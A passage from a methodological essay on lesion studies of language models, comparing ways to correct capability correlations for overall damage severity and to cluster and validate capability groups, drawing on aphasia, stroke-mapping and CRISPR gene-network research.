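*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, by Roll and colleagues, separates how much damage a lesion does from what kind of damage it does. They lesioned four attention matrices and three matrices from the blocks of neurons (also called feed-forward blocks), at doses of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The models answered 20 prompts, and another language model checked the resulting 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. An output's symptom burden is the total number of symptoms in it, and a lesion's symptom profile is how often each symptom occurs.

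Both kinds of lesion produced symptoms at nearly the same rate. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of outputs after neuron-block lesions and 56.8 percent after attention lesions, with averages of 1.45 and 1.35 symptoms per output.

Roll and colleagues compared how often each symptom occurred after the two kinds of lesion, always within the same model, layer and dose. They averaged each symptom's difference over 360 such combinations, then calculated the Euclidean distance between the two profiles, which was 3.73 percentage points. Answers with unclear meaning contributed most to this distance, as they were 2.7 points more common after neuron-block lesions. The team then tried to eliminate the distance by removing differences in visible damage.

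| Comparison | Distance in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same model, layer and dose | 3.73 |
| Overall symptom rate subtracted from each profile | 3.21 |
| Lesions matched on length of output | 3.25 |
| Lesions matched on symptom burden | 4.60 |
| Lesions matched on both | 4.22 |

The distance remained clearly above zero every time, so a difference in overall burden doesn't explain it. The increase after matching on burden probably means little, because matching uses fewer of the attention lesions, which adds noise, and noise tends to make distances larger.

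The difference is small, though, about as large as the typical change in profile from one dose to the next (3.68 points). A classifier that predicted from a single profile whether a lesion had hit attention or a neuron block was right only 55 percent of the time on a model it had not seen, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

In two models, Roll and colleagues also matched 96 pairs of lesions on how much they changed the next-word predictions and the final internal state. The profiles within a pair still differed by a median of 27 points. This result is harder to interpret because it compares single lesions instead of averages, and even two random draws of the same lesion differed by 13.5 points in their earlier check. They acknowledge that none of these controls fully matches the effects of the two kinds of lesion across all models and layers.

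Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, also affected burden and profile differently. The tuned versions had 81 percent fewer symptoms, but their profiles had an average correlation of 0.857 with those of the untuned versions. Overall severity can evidently change a great deal while the proportions of different symptoms stay similar.

Some symptoms are common in the outputs of nearly all the models, and others almost never occur. Repetition appeared in 43.4 percent of outputs and empty speech in 0.2 percent. Two profiles with the same common and rare symptoms will correlate strongly even if the lesions work in different ways, so the correlation between the two versions is not evidence that they have the same modules. The profiles of different model families were also very similar, with average cosines of about 0.94.

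A raw symptom rate can also consist mostly of symptoms that the model shows without any damage. On prompts that asked for connected text, symptoms such as repetition and drifting off topic averaged 33.4 percent in lesioned models, but their rate was already 32.3 percent in intact ones. When Roll and colleagues subtracted the intact rates, the contrast between attention and neuron blocks on six selected symptoms stayed about the same.

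### A case where severity remains a possible explanation

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models process different languages with the same weights, and whether those weights help predict human brain activity. They took six models with 7 to 14 billion weights and trained each one further on novels in English, Chinese and French. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by how strongly it affected the model's errors during this training.

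For the core lesion, they added up each weight's scores for the three languages and zeroed the top 1 percent in each part of each layer. For the language-specific lesions, they zeroed the 1 percent of weights that ranked highest in importance for one language relative to the other two. They then used the models' internal activity to predict the brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

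The core lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by an average of 60 percent. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models have a core shared by all three languages and that this core matters for predicting brain activity.

However, in one of the models, the lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That is far worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 150,000 because the model's vocabulary has about 150,000 words and pieces of words. Almost anything a researcher measures in a model this damaged will get worse, including its ability to predict brain scans in any language. Choosing weights by adding up their importance across languages makes this outcome likely, because it favours parts that the model uses for every language.

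Cui and colleagues say that their controls don't fully rule out this general degradation as an explanation. One control zeroed random weights and did much less harm to the brain predictions. This shows that losing weights is not enough to cause the effect, but the control matched only the number of weights removed, not the overall damage to the model. They also point out that the predictions worsened most in brain regions specialised for language. But the intact models made their best predictions in those regions, so general degradation could also cause the largest losses there.

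The evidence for language-specific weights is less vulnerable to this objection. In the example model, the lesion aimed at each language weakened predictions most for native speakers of that language. Differences in overall severity can't easily produce this pattern, because they would rank the three lesions' harm in the same order for every group of speakers. These effects were smaller than those of the core lesion, and the English and French lesions each affected both English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers.

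Cui and colleagues propose settling the question about the shared core by varying the percentage of weights removed and comparing lesions that remove different weights but leave the models equally good at predicting text.

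## Correcting for overall severity

Researchers have several ways to remove the effect of severity before they correlate capabilities. Corrections based on the dose are fairly safe, because the experimenter set the dose before any damage occurred. Corrections based on the damage are riskier, because they can make unrelated capabilities look opposed and can erase a real group of related ones.

### Corrections based on the dose

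The simplest remedy is to give every lesion the same dose. In the earlier example of two capabilities that each depend on 100 parts and share none, this lowers the correlation from 0.93 to 0. If every lesion removes exactly the same number of parts, the expected correlation is slightly negative, because a lesion that removes more of the parts one capability needs must remove fewer of the rest. In a network of 1,000 parts, it would be −0.11.

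If the data already mix doses, a researcher can regress out the dose. For each capability, they fit a straight line that predicts the loss from the dose, then keep only the residual, which is the actual loss minus the predicted one. In the example, a dose of 30 percent causes an average loss of 0.30 nats on arithmetic, so a lesion that causes a loss of 0.34 nats has a residual of 0.04. The regression removes the covariance due to dose and leaves the covariance due to shared parts. The residuals have a correlation of 0 if the capabilities share no parts and 0.30 if they share 30 of their 100. Before the correction, the correlations in those two cases were 0.93 and 0.95.

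A straight line corrects for severity only if losses rise in proportion to the dose. Suppose they rose with the square of the dose instead, still reaching 0.5 nats at a dose of 50 percent, with the same random variation around the average. The line would miss the curve in the same way for both capabilities, so their corrected losses would still have a correlation of about 0.45 even if the capabilities shared no parts. A study that uses a few fixed doses can avoid this by subtracting each capability's average loss at each dose.

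Neither remedy fixes the example with a universal part. Every lesion in that example has a dose of 10 percent, so there is no variation in dose to regress out, and the correlation stays at 0.96. If the dose is varied and then regressed out, the residuals of both capabilities still jump by 0.5 nats whenever the universal part is missing, and their correlation is again 0.96.

Correcting for the part itself does help. Adding its column from the lesion table to the regression reduces the correlation to 0, but the researcher has to know which part to add. Regression on the lesion table will usually find a single part with a large effect, but it can easily miss a set of neurons that matters only when all of them are gone.

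### Corrections based on the damage

When researchers don't know what makes some lesions worse than others, they can estimate each lesion's severity from the damage matrix, usually by averaging its loss across all capabilities. The obvious correction is to subtract that average from every entry in the lesion's row.

Suppose there are *k* capabilities whose losses are independent and have the same variance, *σ*². Their mean, *M*, has a variance of *σ*²/*k*, and its covariance with each capability is also *σ*²/*k*. After subtraction,

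cov(*A* − *M*, *B* − *M*) = 0 − *σ*²/*k* − *σ*²/*k* + *σ*²/*k* = −*σ*²/*k*

var(*A* − *M*) = *σ*² − 2*σ*²/*k* + *σ*²/*k* = *σ*²(*k* − 1)/*k*

*r* = −1 / (*k* − 1)

Each row now has to add up to zero, so five unrelated capabilities end up with a correlation of −0.25 between every pair. With two capabilities the correlation is −1, and with twenty it is −0.05. If a lesion lowers the rhyming score by 10 points and leaves the other four scores unchanged, the mean drop is 2 points, and the corrected matrix shows the other four improving by 2 points.

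Subtracting the mean would still give −0.25 if the five capabilities had started with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. A corrected correlation can therefore only show whether a pair is more closely related than the average pair in the same set of tests, and adding or dropping a few tests can change the answer.

Subtraction also assumes that a severe lesion lowers every capability's score by the same amount. Suppose lesions differ only in severity, and each one lowers two capabilities by *h* points and two more fragile ones by 8*h*. Subtracting the mean loss of 4.5*h* leaves −3.5*h* for the first two and +3.5*h* for the others, so the matrix seems to contain two perfectly opposed modules. Dividing each column by its standard deviation before subtracting prevents this.

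Regressing out the mean damage also accounts for differences in fragility, because each capability gets its own slope. But when the capabilities are independent and have equal variances, every slope is 1, so regression gives the same correlation of −0.25 as subtracting the mean.

Matching lesions on total damage has the same problem, because among lesions with the same total, a larger loss in one capability has to come with smaller losses in others. Matching also discards every lesion without a partner. It is better suited to comparing two kinds of lesion, as Roll and colleagues did with attention and neuron-block lesions, than to correlating capabilities.

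Another remedy is to drop the first principal component and rebuild the matrix from the rest. This is practically the same as subtracting the mean when severity dominates and affects all capabilities equally, but it removes a real module if that module dominates instead. In an example with five capabilities measured at a fixed dose and no effect common to all five, three capabilities form a group with correlations of 0.80, and the other two are uncorrelated with the group and each other. The first component accounts for 52 percent of the variation and involves only the group. Dropping it changes the correlations inside the group from 0.80 to −0.50.

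Whitening is more drastic still. It rescales all the principal components to the same variance, so that none dominates. Whitening the capabilities makes every correlation between them zero by definition, which leaves nothing to group. (Gene researchers whiten their data in the other direction, with much better results.)

For each pair of capabilities, a gentler option is to regress out the mean of all the others. Leaving out the pair avoids the forced negative correlations. The correction is incomplete when there are few tests, because their mean is a rough estimate of severity. In the varying-dose example, it reduces the correlation to 0.25 with five capabilities and to 0.05 with twenty. It also fails when one group makes up most of the tests. If 15 of 20 capabilities have correlations of 0.80 with each other, the correction lowers those correlations to 0.18.

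The table shows the results of applying each remedy to sets of five capabilities. The last two columns are for the set with a real group of three. The figures for matching assume that losses are roughly normally distributed.

| Remedy | Dose varies, no shared parts | One universal part | Inside the real group | Between the group and the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 |
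| Fix the dose | 0 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Regress out dose | 0 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Match on total damage | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.50 |
| Regress out mean damage | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.50 |
| Subtract each lesion's mean | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.43 | −0.56 |
| Drop the first component | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Whiten the capabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regress out the mean of the other capabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

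Brain-imaging researchers have argued for years about an equivalent step, regressing the whole brain's average activity out of the activity at each point. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* describes a 2005 study that found two brain networks with opposite activity but did not address how this step affected them. Two papers gave opposite advice on the question in 2009. According to *Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression Enhances Functional Connectivity*, the step can produce spurious negative correlations, mainly because the mathematics forces some correlations to be negative.

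### What happens when researchers control for a second deficit

Stroke researchers often try to find the brain region behind one deficit by controlling for another that tends to occur with it. In *Post‐stroke cognitive deficits rarely come alone*, Sperber, Nolingberg and Karnath (2019) tested this practice on simulated deficits, whose causes they knew.

They used brain scans of 100 people with strokes in the right hemisphere and chose pairs of nearby regions that a stroke might damage together. In one set of 30 pairs the two regions were separate, and in another they partly overlapped. For each patient, they simulated a target deficit that grew with damage to one region and a second deficit that grew with damage to the other. Random noise made up either 30 or 50 percent of the maximum score. They then tried to recover the target's region by testing, at each point in the brain, whether patients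 with damage there had worse scores. The table shows how many of the 30 analyses in each condition found anything.

| Simulated deficits | No control | Control for lesion size | Control for second deficit | Control for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regions, 30% noise | 30 | 30 | 23 | 24 |
| Overlapping regions, 30% noise | 29 | 29 | 11 | 15 |
| Separate regions, 50% noise | 30 | 28 | 8 | 9 |
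| Overlapping regions, 50% noise | 29 | 28 | 1 | 2 |

Controlling for the second deficit removed most of the findings in three of the four conditions, and in the worst case only 1 analysis in 30 still found anything. The regression removes the signal the two deficits share but leaves all the target's noise. When the regions overlap, some of the removed signal comes from the tissue the researchers are looking for.

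Some analyses found only places where damage seemed to make the symptoms milder. This is probably the same artefact that produces the false improvements after subtracting a mean. The regression subtracts a fraction of the second deficit from the target, so damage that causes only the second deficit lowers the corrected score.

For the analyses that still found something, Sperber and colleagues measured how much each map overlapped with the true region and how far apart their centres were. Controlling for the second deficit brought the centres closer in one comparison, but more often it made the maps worse. It didn't help even when the goal was to find only tissue involved in the target deficit and not the other. Controlling for lesion size alone gave the best average on both measures in every condition they analysed. They left out the condition with hardly any findings.

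They explain the failure with a causal argument. If a stroke damages two regions and each causes its own deficit, neither deficit affects the other, and controlling for one removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Control is appropriate when the second deficit directly changes the target score. For instance, a patient who has lost language may fail a spoken test of another ability. Likewise, in networks it makes sense to control a multiple-choice history score for a test of answer format, but not for rhyming just because history and rhyming decline together.

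A second experiment applied principal component analysis to 46 patients' scores for arm weakness and for spatial neglect, which is a failure to attend to one side of space. These deficits should have no brain region in common, but their correlation was 0.51, and the first component explained 75.3 percent of the variance. With two standardized scores, that percentage is always (1 + *r*) / 2, so it adds no information beyond the correlation. The component's map had 23 significant points at a strict statistical threshold and 10,476 at a more lenient one, but none remained significant when the researchers controlled for lesion size.

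Controlling for lesion size wasn't always enough, though. They also simulated ten pairs of deficits from regions that neither overlapped nor touched. All ten first components produced significant maps of a shared function that didn't exist, with an average of 72,170 points before controlling for lesion size and 19,348 after.

Deficits can be correlated across stroke patients because they depend on the same brain region, because one artery supplies the different regions they depend on, or because larger strokes tend to cause worse deficits overall. A principal component summarizes this correlation but doesn't explain it. In a network, choosing each part to damage independently of the others rules out only the equivalent of the shared artery, so the correlation could still come from shared parts or from the total amount of damage.

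### When components remain usable

Components can still be useful if researchers give several tests of each ability and rotate the components instead of dropping the first. Rotation keeps all the components but redraws the axes, so that each test depends mainly on one of them. Butler, Lambon Ralph and Woollams (2014), in *Capturing multidimensionality in stroke aphasia*, did this with 17 tests of language and reasoning in 31 people with long-term aphasia.

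Before rotation, every test loaded heavily on the first component, which the researchers interpreted as overall severity. Its correlation with lesion volume was −0.545, so larger lesions went with worse performance. After rotation, three components together explained 82 percent of the variance. They corresponded to the sounds of words, the meanings of words, and general reasoning. The sound component was related to damage in the middle and back of the upper temporal lobe, and the meaning component to damage near its front. The reasoning component had no clear location.

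Adding lesion volume to the analysis didn't change this pattern. Results from single tests were less robust. The researchers had picked a synonym test without using the components, and the region linked to it disappeared once they took lesion volume into account. Individual patients also fitted the maps. One man scored poorly on sound and well on meaning, another patient had the reverse, and each had a stroke that mainly covered the region for the weaker ability.

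But rotation doesn't remove severity. The severity score had correlations of 0.766, 0.500 and 0.405 with the three rotated components. Their squares add up to 1, so the components together still contain all of the severity score, with the largest share in the one for sound. The check against lesion volume is also weaker than it seems, since all ten false components passed the same check in Sperber and colleagues' simulations. In *Reclassifying stroke lesion anatomy*, Bonkhoff, Xu and colleagues (2021) criticize models that reduce a stroke to simple features such as its volume, because this discards the anatomy.

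With rotated components, each map shows only regions related to one component and not the others, so regions that serve several abilities tend to drop out. Butler and colleagues say this is probably why much of the frontal and parietal damage in their patients appeared in no map. The same approach applied to a neural network could miss the parts that two modules share.

The number of components also depends on the tests and patients. *Noun and verb processing in aphasia* (Alyahya, Halai and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method with 48 patients and found five components, including separate ones for producing and recognizing the sounds of words.

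*A low-dimensional structure of neurological impairment in stroke* (Bisogno, Favaretto and colleagues, 2021) treats shared variance as the main finding rather than a nuisance. The researchers analysed bedside tests of 158 people in Italy about a week after a first stroke. Three components explained nearly half the variance. One combined language, calculation, skilled movement and memory, another combined left-sided weakness with visual and attention problems, and the third was mostly right-sided weakness. Data from 132 patients in the United States, who took a much longer set of tests, produced three similar components that explained 49 percent of the variance.

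Bisogno and colleagues interpret the components as the effects of focal damage on widespread brain networks. They checked whether the branches of the main artery could explain the components and found little connection in the Italian group and none in a subset of the American one. This makes a purely vascular explanation less likely, which replication alone could not do because strokes follow the same arteries in both countries. However, they fixed the number of components at three in advance to match the earlier American study, and these components leave about half of the variance unexplained.

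### How gene researchers handle severity

The geneticists who link genes when the same cancer cell lines depend on them also have to correct for severity. In their data, a gene corresponds to a capability and a cell line to a lesion. Some cell lines respond more strongly to the disabling of almost any gene, much as some lesions harm almost every capability.

Boyle, Pritchard and Greenleaf (2018), in *High‐resolution mapping of cancer cell networks using co‐functional interactions*, measured this nonspecific effect with olfactory receptor genes, which help people smell and shouldn't affect a cancer cell's growth. Across 436 cell lines, these genes' scores still often rose and fell together. The researchers calculated principal components from these genes alone, found five that explained more variance than expected by chance, and subtracted them from the scores of every gene.

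They aren't sure what the first component represents. It correlated strongly with the spread of the olfactory scores within each cell line (*r* = −0.89), which could reflect differences in how the experiments measured growth or in the health of the cells. A different set of control genes gave nearly the same component (*r* = 0.92), so it doesn't depend much on the choice of controls.

The researchers also used pairs of olfactory genes to measure how large a correlation can get when there is no real link, and set the threshold for all other pairs accordingly. With a false discovery rate of 10 percent, 30,761 pairs of genes passed before the correction and 1,528,726 after it. The larger number is up to ten times the estimated number of human gene pairs that physically interact, so it isn't evidence of accuracy in itself. Stronger evidence is that the corrected data linked 54 percent of the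 pairs that belong to the same known protein complex. The correction also made it easier to tell whether two cell lines came from the same tissue, although the researchers hadn't used tissue to design it.

Kim, Dede and colleagues (2019) used simpler remedies in *A network of human functional gene interactions from knockout fitness screens*. They gave every cell line the same distribution of scores, discarded poor experiments, and kept only genes that mattered in at least three of the remaining cell lines. The last two steps doubled the enrichment for pairs of genes in the same known pathway.

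Gheorghe and Hart (2022), in *Optimal construction of a functional interaction network from pooled library CRISPR fitness*, compared combinations of these methods on 17,834 genes in 730 cell lines. For each combination, they took the 50,000 most similar gene pairs and counted how many belonged to the same known pathway. Whitening helped the most, however they scored the genes. After whitening, the olfactory correction gave no further improvement.

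Their whitening works across cell lines, not across genes. It finds the principal components of the cell lines and divides each by its standard deviation:

whitened data = *D*^(−1/2) *E*ᵀ *X*

where *X* is the data with one row per cell line, the columns of *E* are the directions of the components, and *D* contains their variances. This stops a large family of similar cell lines from counting as many independent experiments. The database has more than ten times as many lung cancer lines as prostate cancer lines, for example. Correlations became much smaller after whitening even as the ranking of pairs improved, so a threshold chosen for the original data would be wrong for the whitened data.

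More recently, Hassan, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensionality reduction methods for extracting functional networks from large‐scale CRISPR screens*, used robust principal component analysis, which splits the matrix into broad patterns that many genes share and rare, specific effects. They discarded the broad patterns, repeated this at several strengths of correction, and merged the resulting networks. The merged network recovered more known complexes than whitening did, while the olfactory correction helped little. Different complexes were clearest at different strengths, which suggests that no single amount of correction suits every group. Another method, based on a neural network, removed the dominant pattern efficiently but also removed the signal of many smaller complexes.

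### What would work for a network

The geneticists' kind of whitening usually won't work on a damage matrix, because it needs more columns than lesions. The geneticists had far more genes than cell lines, whereas a lesion study might have 20 capabilities and 1,000 lesions. With so few capabilities, whitening across lesions makes every pair of them equally unrelated, whatever the lesions did. A researcher could get enough columns by giving each of 10,000 test items its own, but single items are very noisy. Lesion studies also need whitening less, because independent random lesions don't fall into related groups as cancer cell lines do, and a researcher can avoid making 300 lesions in one layer and 20 in another.

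A more practical equivalent of the olfactory genes would be a set of control measures that any badly damaged model should fail, such as copying a word, answering a question that contains its own answer, or finishing a sentence without repeating itself. A researcher could then calculate principal components from the controls alone and regress them out of the capability scores. Afterwards, the correlations between pairs of controls that ought to be unrelated would indicate how much spurious correlation remains.

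The comparison is imperfect because biologists have good reason to think that a cancer cell doesn't need a sense of smell, whereas every test of a language model depends on something in the model. If copying a word uses the same attention heads as rhyming, correcting for copying will erase part of a rhyming module. Repeating the analysis with a different set of controls is therefore essential.

Gene researchers can also check their corrections against decades of work on pathways and protein complexes, but nobody has a comparable catalogue for language models. One substitute is to check that two tests of the same capability are still correlated after the correction. Another is to invent groups, as Sperber and colleagues invented deficits. The researcher assigns two imaginary capabilities to chosen sets of parts, calculates their losses from the real lesion table, adds realistic noise, and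 checks whether the correction recovers the overlap between the two sets.

### Severity can be a real mechanism

There is a serious objection to correcting for anything except the dose, meaning how much of the network is removed. The experimenter varies the dose, so any correlation this produces shows only that both capabilities suffer when more of the network is missing. Any correlation beyond noise that remains after correcting for dose comes from which parts are removed. It is a fact about the network, and further correction could remove it.

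In the gene data, for example, Hassan and colleagues removed a pattern that came mostly from mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. At one fairly strict threshold, mitochondrial complexes accounted for about 80 percent of the correctly linked pairs. The researchers call this pattern highly relevant to biology, but they removed it because it hid everything else.

The choice of tests can also affect whether a mechanism looks like overall severity. Suppose ten reasoning tests all depend on one mechanism for holding an intermediate result. If a study uses those ten tests and one rhyming test, the mechanism will dominate the average and look like overall severity. If the study also includes ten language tests, the same mechanism will look like a reasoning module.

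The right correction depends on the question. Correlations corrected only for dose are suited to testing whether two capabilities need any of the same parts, while a correction for universal parts is suited to testing whether they share more than most capabilities do. Anyone who removes a component should also report which parts produce it and which capabilities it spares, because a component that leaves rhyming intact does not reflect a general breakdown.

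### An order of analysis

It is best to start with corrections based on what the experimenter did and leave those based on the damage until later.

1. Report the raw correlations, with the first component's share of the variance and its loadings.
2. Remove the effect of the dose by subtracting each capability's average loss at each dose. If there are enough lesions, analyse each dose separately as well.
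3. Look for universal parts with a regression on the lesion table, and read the outputs of the worst lesions. Add the universal parts to the regression, set aside lesions that left the model producing garbled text, and report the correlations with and without these steps.
4. If nearly all the correlations are still high, regress out the control measures. Without controls, use the mean of the other capabilities, leaving out the pair in question.
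5. Try subtracting the mean or dropping the first component only as a test of how robust the groups are. Compare the results with −1/(*k* − 1) instead of zero, and don't interpret a negative correlation as competition between capabilities.
6. Run the whole procedure on invented capabilities, some with shared parts and some without. If it finds groups among those that share nothing, or misses the ones that share a lot, change the procedure before interpreting the real data.

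## Grouping the capabilities and testing the groups

After correcting for severity, a researcher uses the correlations between capabilities to sort them into groups. Clustering software always produces groups, so most of the work is showing that the same ones would not have appeared without modules.

### From correlations to groups

Hierarchical clustering builds a tree by joining the two most similar capabilities, then repeatedly joining the most similar groups until only one is left. In a common version called average linkage, the similarity of two groups is the average correlation between their members. In the toy matrix of five lesions, arithmetic and code join at 0.93, and rhyming joins them at −0.63, the average of −0.68 and −0.58. The researcher then cuts the tree at some height, and each branch below the cut is a group. The method suits a few dozen capabilities, especially if small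 groups may sit inside larger ones, but the tree doesn't determine where to cut it.

Community detection treats capabilities as points in a network and correlations as links of different strengths. The Louvain method starts with each point in its own group and moves points between groups whenever this raises a score called modularity. It then merges each group into a single point and repeats. Modularity is

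*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*), summed over pairs in the same group

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between points *i* and *j*, *k*ᵢ is the total strength of *i*'s links, and 2*m* is the sum of all the *k*'s. The subtracted term is the strength we would expect if it depended only on how well connected the two points are. Louvain chooses the number of groups itself and is fast, so it suits studies with hundreds of datasets or thousands of single test items.

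This expectation was designed for networks and fits correlations badly. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2013) shows that it is biased against large groups. Suppose seven capabilities correlate perfectly with each other, three others do the same, and the two sets are unrelated. The expected correlation is then 0.84 inside the large group and 0.16 inside the small one, so the large group's actual correlation of 1 barely exceeds expectation. Even in ordinary networks, maximizing modularity tends to merge small groups and break up large ones, and avoiding both errors at once seems impossible, according to *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011).

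Both methods, in their usual forms, put each capability in exactly one group. Factor analysis allows a capability to belong to more than one. It describes a capability's losses as the sum of a few hidden factors, each multiplied by a loading, plus noise specific to that capability. Suppose arithmetic has a loading of 0.8 on one factor, grammar has 0.8 on a second, uncorrelated factor, and word problems have 0.6 on both. The correlation between two capabilities is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor, so word problems have a correlation of 0.48 with both arithmetic and grammar, which are uncorrelated with each other. A clustering program would have to group word problems with one or the other, even though they are equally related to both.

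That makes factor analysis the best choice when capabilities draw on several mechanisms, as they probably do in a language model. It works best with at least three tests for each expected factor, and researchers must judge how many factors to use. *Post-stroke cognitive impairment* describes it as unclear how far a few factors can capture the differences even between stroke patients.

### Groups in noise

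A clustering method set to produce four groups will produce four, even from random numbers. Methods that choose the number of groups themselves have the same problem. In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025), modularity optimization found at least two communities in every simulated network of ten or more points, including networks whose links had been randomized. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) points out that random networks can also reach fairly high modularity, so the score is little help in judging whether the groups are real.

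To test whether the groups reflect real structure, researchers compare them with groups from a null model, which is artificial data without that structure. The simplest null model shuffles each column of the damage matrix separately. Each capability keeps its own losses, but they are reassigned to random lesions, so only chance correlations between capabilities remain.

Shuffling removes the correlations caused by severity along with any caused by modules, so differences in severity alone will pass the test. In the earlier example of ten unrelated capabilities and a varying dose, the first principal component accounted for 93 percent of the variance. With 1,000 lesions, shuffling would reduce that to about 12 percent, even though the capabilities share no parts. MacMahon and Garlaschelli's data on 445 stocks show the same problem. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the variance along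 the first component, was about 175, while shuffled prices gave a maximum of about 2. Most of that gap comes from the whole market rising and falling together, so it is not evidence of groups of stocks.

Severity can also create a false group when some tests are more reliable than others. Suppose six capabilities share nothing except a severity factor. Three have long, reliable tests with loadings of 0.9 on that factor, and three have short, noisy tests with loadings of 0.3. The correlations are 0.81 among the reliable tests, 0.27 between a reliable and a noisy test, and 0.09 among the noisy ones. Clustering puts the three reliable tests in a tight group, and shuffling the columns never produces a group that tight.

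### A null that keeps severity

A better null keeps one general factor and the noise, and removes everything else. In the example, it would reproduce the correlation of 0.81, so the group of three would no longer look surprising. With one factor, any four capabilities must satisfy *r*₁₂*r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃*r*₂₄. If tests 1 and 2 are reliable and tests 3 and 4 are noisy, this holds because 0.81 × 0.09 equals 0.27 × 0.27. If the noisy tests had correlations of 0.40 with each other instead of 0.09, the left side would be more than four times as large as the right, and a single factor could not explain the matrix.

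The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate a severity score for each lesion, and fit each capability's loss as a function of severity.
2. Simulate a damage matrix with the same number of lesions and capabilities as the real one. Draw severities from the estimated scores, so that the simulation includes catastrophic lesions too, and add noise of the size measured for each test.
3. Put the simulated matrix through the whole analysis, including any correction for severity and the choice of how many groups to form.
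4. Repeat this 999 times and count how often the simulated groups are at least as distinct as the real ones. If that happens 12 times, the *p*-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.013.

Geneticists use a similar approach. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes ClusterDE, a method that simulates data with only one cluster, repeats the original analysis on it, and uses the resulting false discoveries to decide which discoveries from the real data to believe.

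The fit in the first step should allow for curves. In the earlier example with fragilities of 1 and 8, severity alone split the tests into two pairs. No straight-line factor can produce that pattern, so a straight-line null would wrongly confirm two modules. The null also assumes that each test's noise is independent, so tests with shared errors can still form a false group. The test can also miss a real module, because the general factor will absorb any module that dominates the matrix, so a negative result is weak evidence that a network has no modules.

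MacMahon and Garlaschelli build much the same idea into the clustering itself. They replace the expected correlations in the modularity formula with the part of the matrix attributable to noise plus the first component. For *N* capabilities and *T* lesions, noise alone should produce eigenvalues no larger than about

(1 + √(*N*/*T*))²

which is 1.30 for 20 capabilities and 1,000 lesions, and 2.09 for 100 lesions. The formula is exact only for very large matrices. For small ones they recommend shuffling to find the limit, which is a good use of shuffling because the question there is only how much noise to expect.

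### Lesions that define a group cannot confirm it

Suppose 20 capabilities are unrelated and a study uses 100 lesions. The highest correlation among the 190 pairs of capabilities will typically be about 0.27. An ordinary significance test on that pair gives *p* ≈ 0.007, because the test does not correct for the other 189 pairs. Across 100 new lesions, the same pair's expected correlation is zero.

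*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines double dipping as the mistake of using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. This is especially easy to do with clustering. A researcher groups similar capabilities, then reports that correlations are higher within groups than between them, but the clustering algorithm is designed to produce that pattern. MacMahon and Garlaschelli's method guarantees it in the best-scoring grouping. The corrected correlations between two groups can't add up to more than zero, because otherwise merging the groups would improve the score.

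The remedy is to define the groups with one set of lesions and test them with another. Biologists face a similar problem, since they often cluster cells and then look for genes that differ between the clusters. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) explains that this can make genes appear to differ even when the clusters are spurious. Splitting the data is harder in biology because each new cell must first be assigned to a cluster. In a lesion study the groups consist of capabilities, and researchers measure the same capabilities after every lesion, so the groups carry over unchanged.

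Statisticians have also developed tests that account for the clustering step without new data. But according to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, exact results for hierarchical clustering don't automatically apply to longer procedures that build a network and optimize modularity. New lesions usually take so little compute that such tests are unnecessary.

### What to repeat

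Testing the groups on new lesions guards against correlations that arose by chance, but correlations caused by differences in lesion severity will reappear. Each kind of repetition can expose some false groups but not others.

| What is new | False groups it can expose | False groups that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the clustering program | Those that depend on the order in which the program moves points | Any that are in the correlation matrix |
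| Lesions | Chance correlations | Severity, and parts that always go missing together |
| Test items, in another format | Those due to particular questions or to answer format | Severity, and universal parts |
| Network, retrained from new random weights | Accidents of one training run | Severity, and effects of the network's design or training data |

The neurons of a retrained network don't correspond to those of the original, so a researcher has to compare the groups of capabilities instead of individual neurons. A group that appears in only one network may still be real in that network, but it doesn't support a general claim about how networks learn.

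Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model several times, but they can compare existing models, as Han and colleagues did with six models from four families. For each model, they ranked pairs of tasks by how many important neurons the two tasks shared. The average Kendall's τ between two models' rankings was 0.70, so about 85 percent of comparisons came out in the same order. The test is demanding in that the models differ in design as well as in their starting weights, but less so in that all six answered the same prompts.

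### Measuring agreement between two groupings

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. It is 1 when they are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance. For example, it could compare the groups {arithmetic, algebra, code} and {rhyming, spelling, grammar} from one set of lesions with the groups {arithmetic, algebra} and {code, rhyming, spelling, grammar} from a second set.

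Six capabilities form 15 pairs. The first grouping puts 6 of these pairs together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. Another 6 pairs are apart in both, so the groupings agree on 10 of 15 pairs. This share, 0.67, is the plain Rand index. It looks respectable, but random groups of the same sizes would agree fairly often too. On average they would have 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs together in both. The index compares the observed number with this expectation, taking the average of 6 and 7 as the maximum:

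ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

Moving one capability to another group has reduced the adjusted Rand index (ARI) from 1 to 0.32 in a small study. The same change would reduce it only to 0.86 in a study with 20 capabilities in four groups of five, so ARI values from small studies need careful interpretation. The ARI also corrects only for chance agreement, so two groupings that both reflect severity can have an ARI of 1.

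### Cognitive skills in Llama 2

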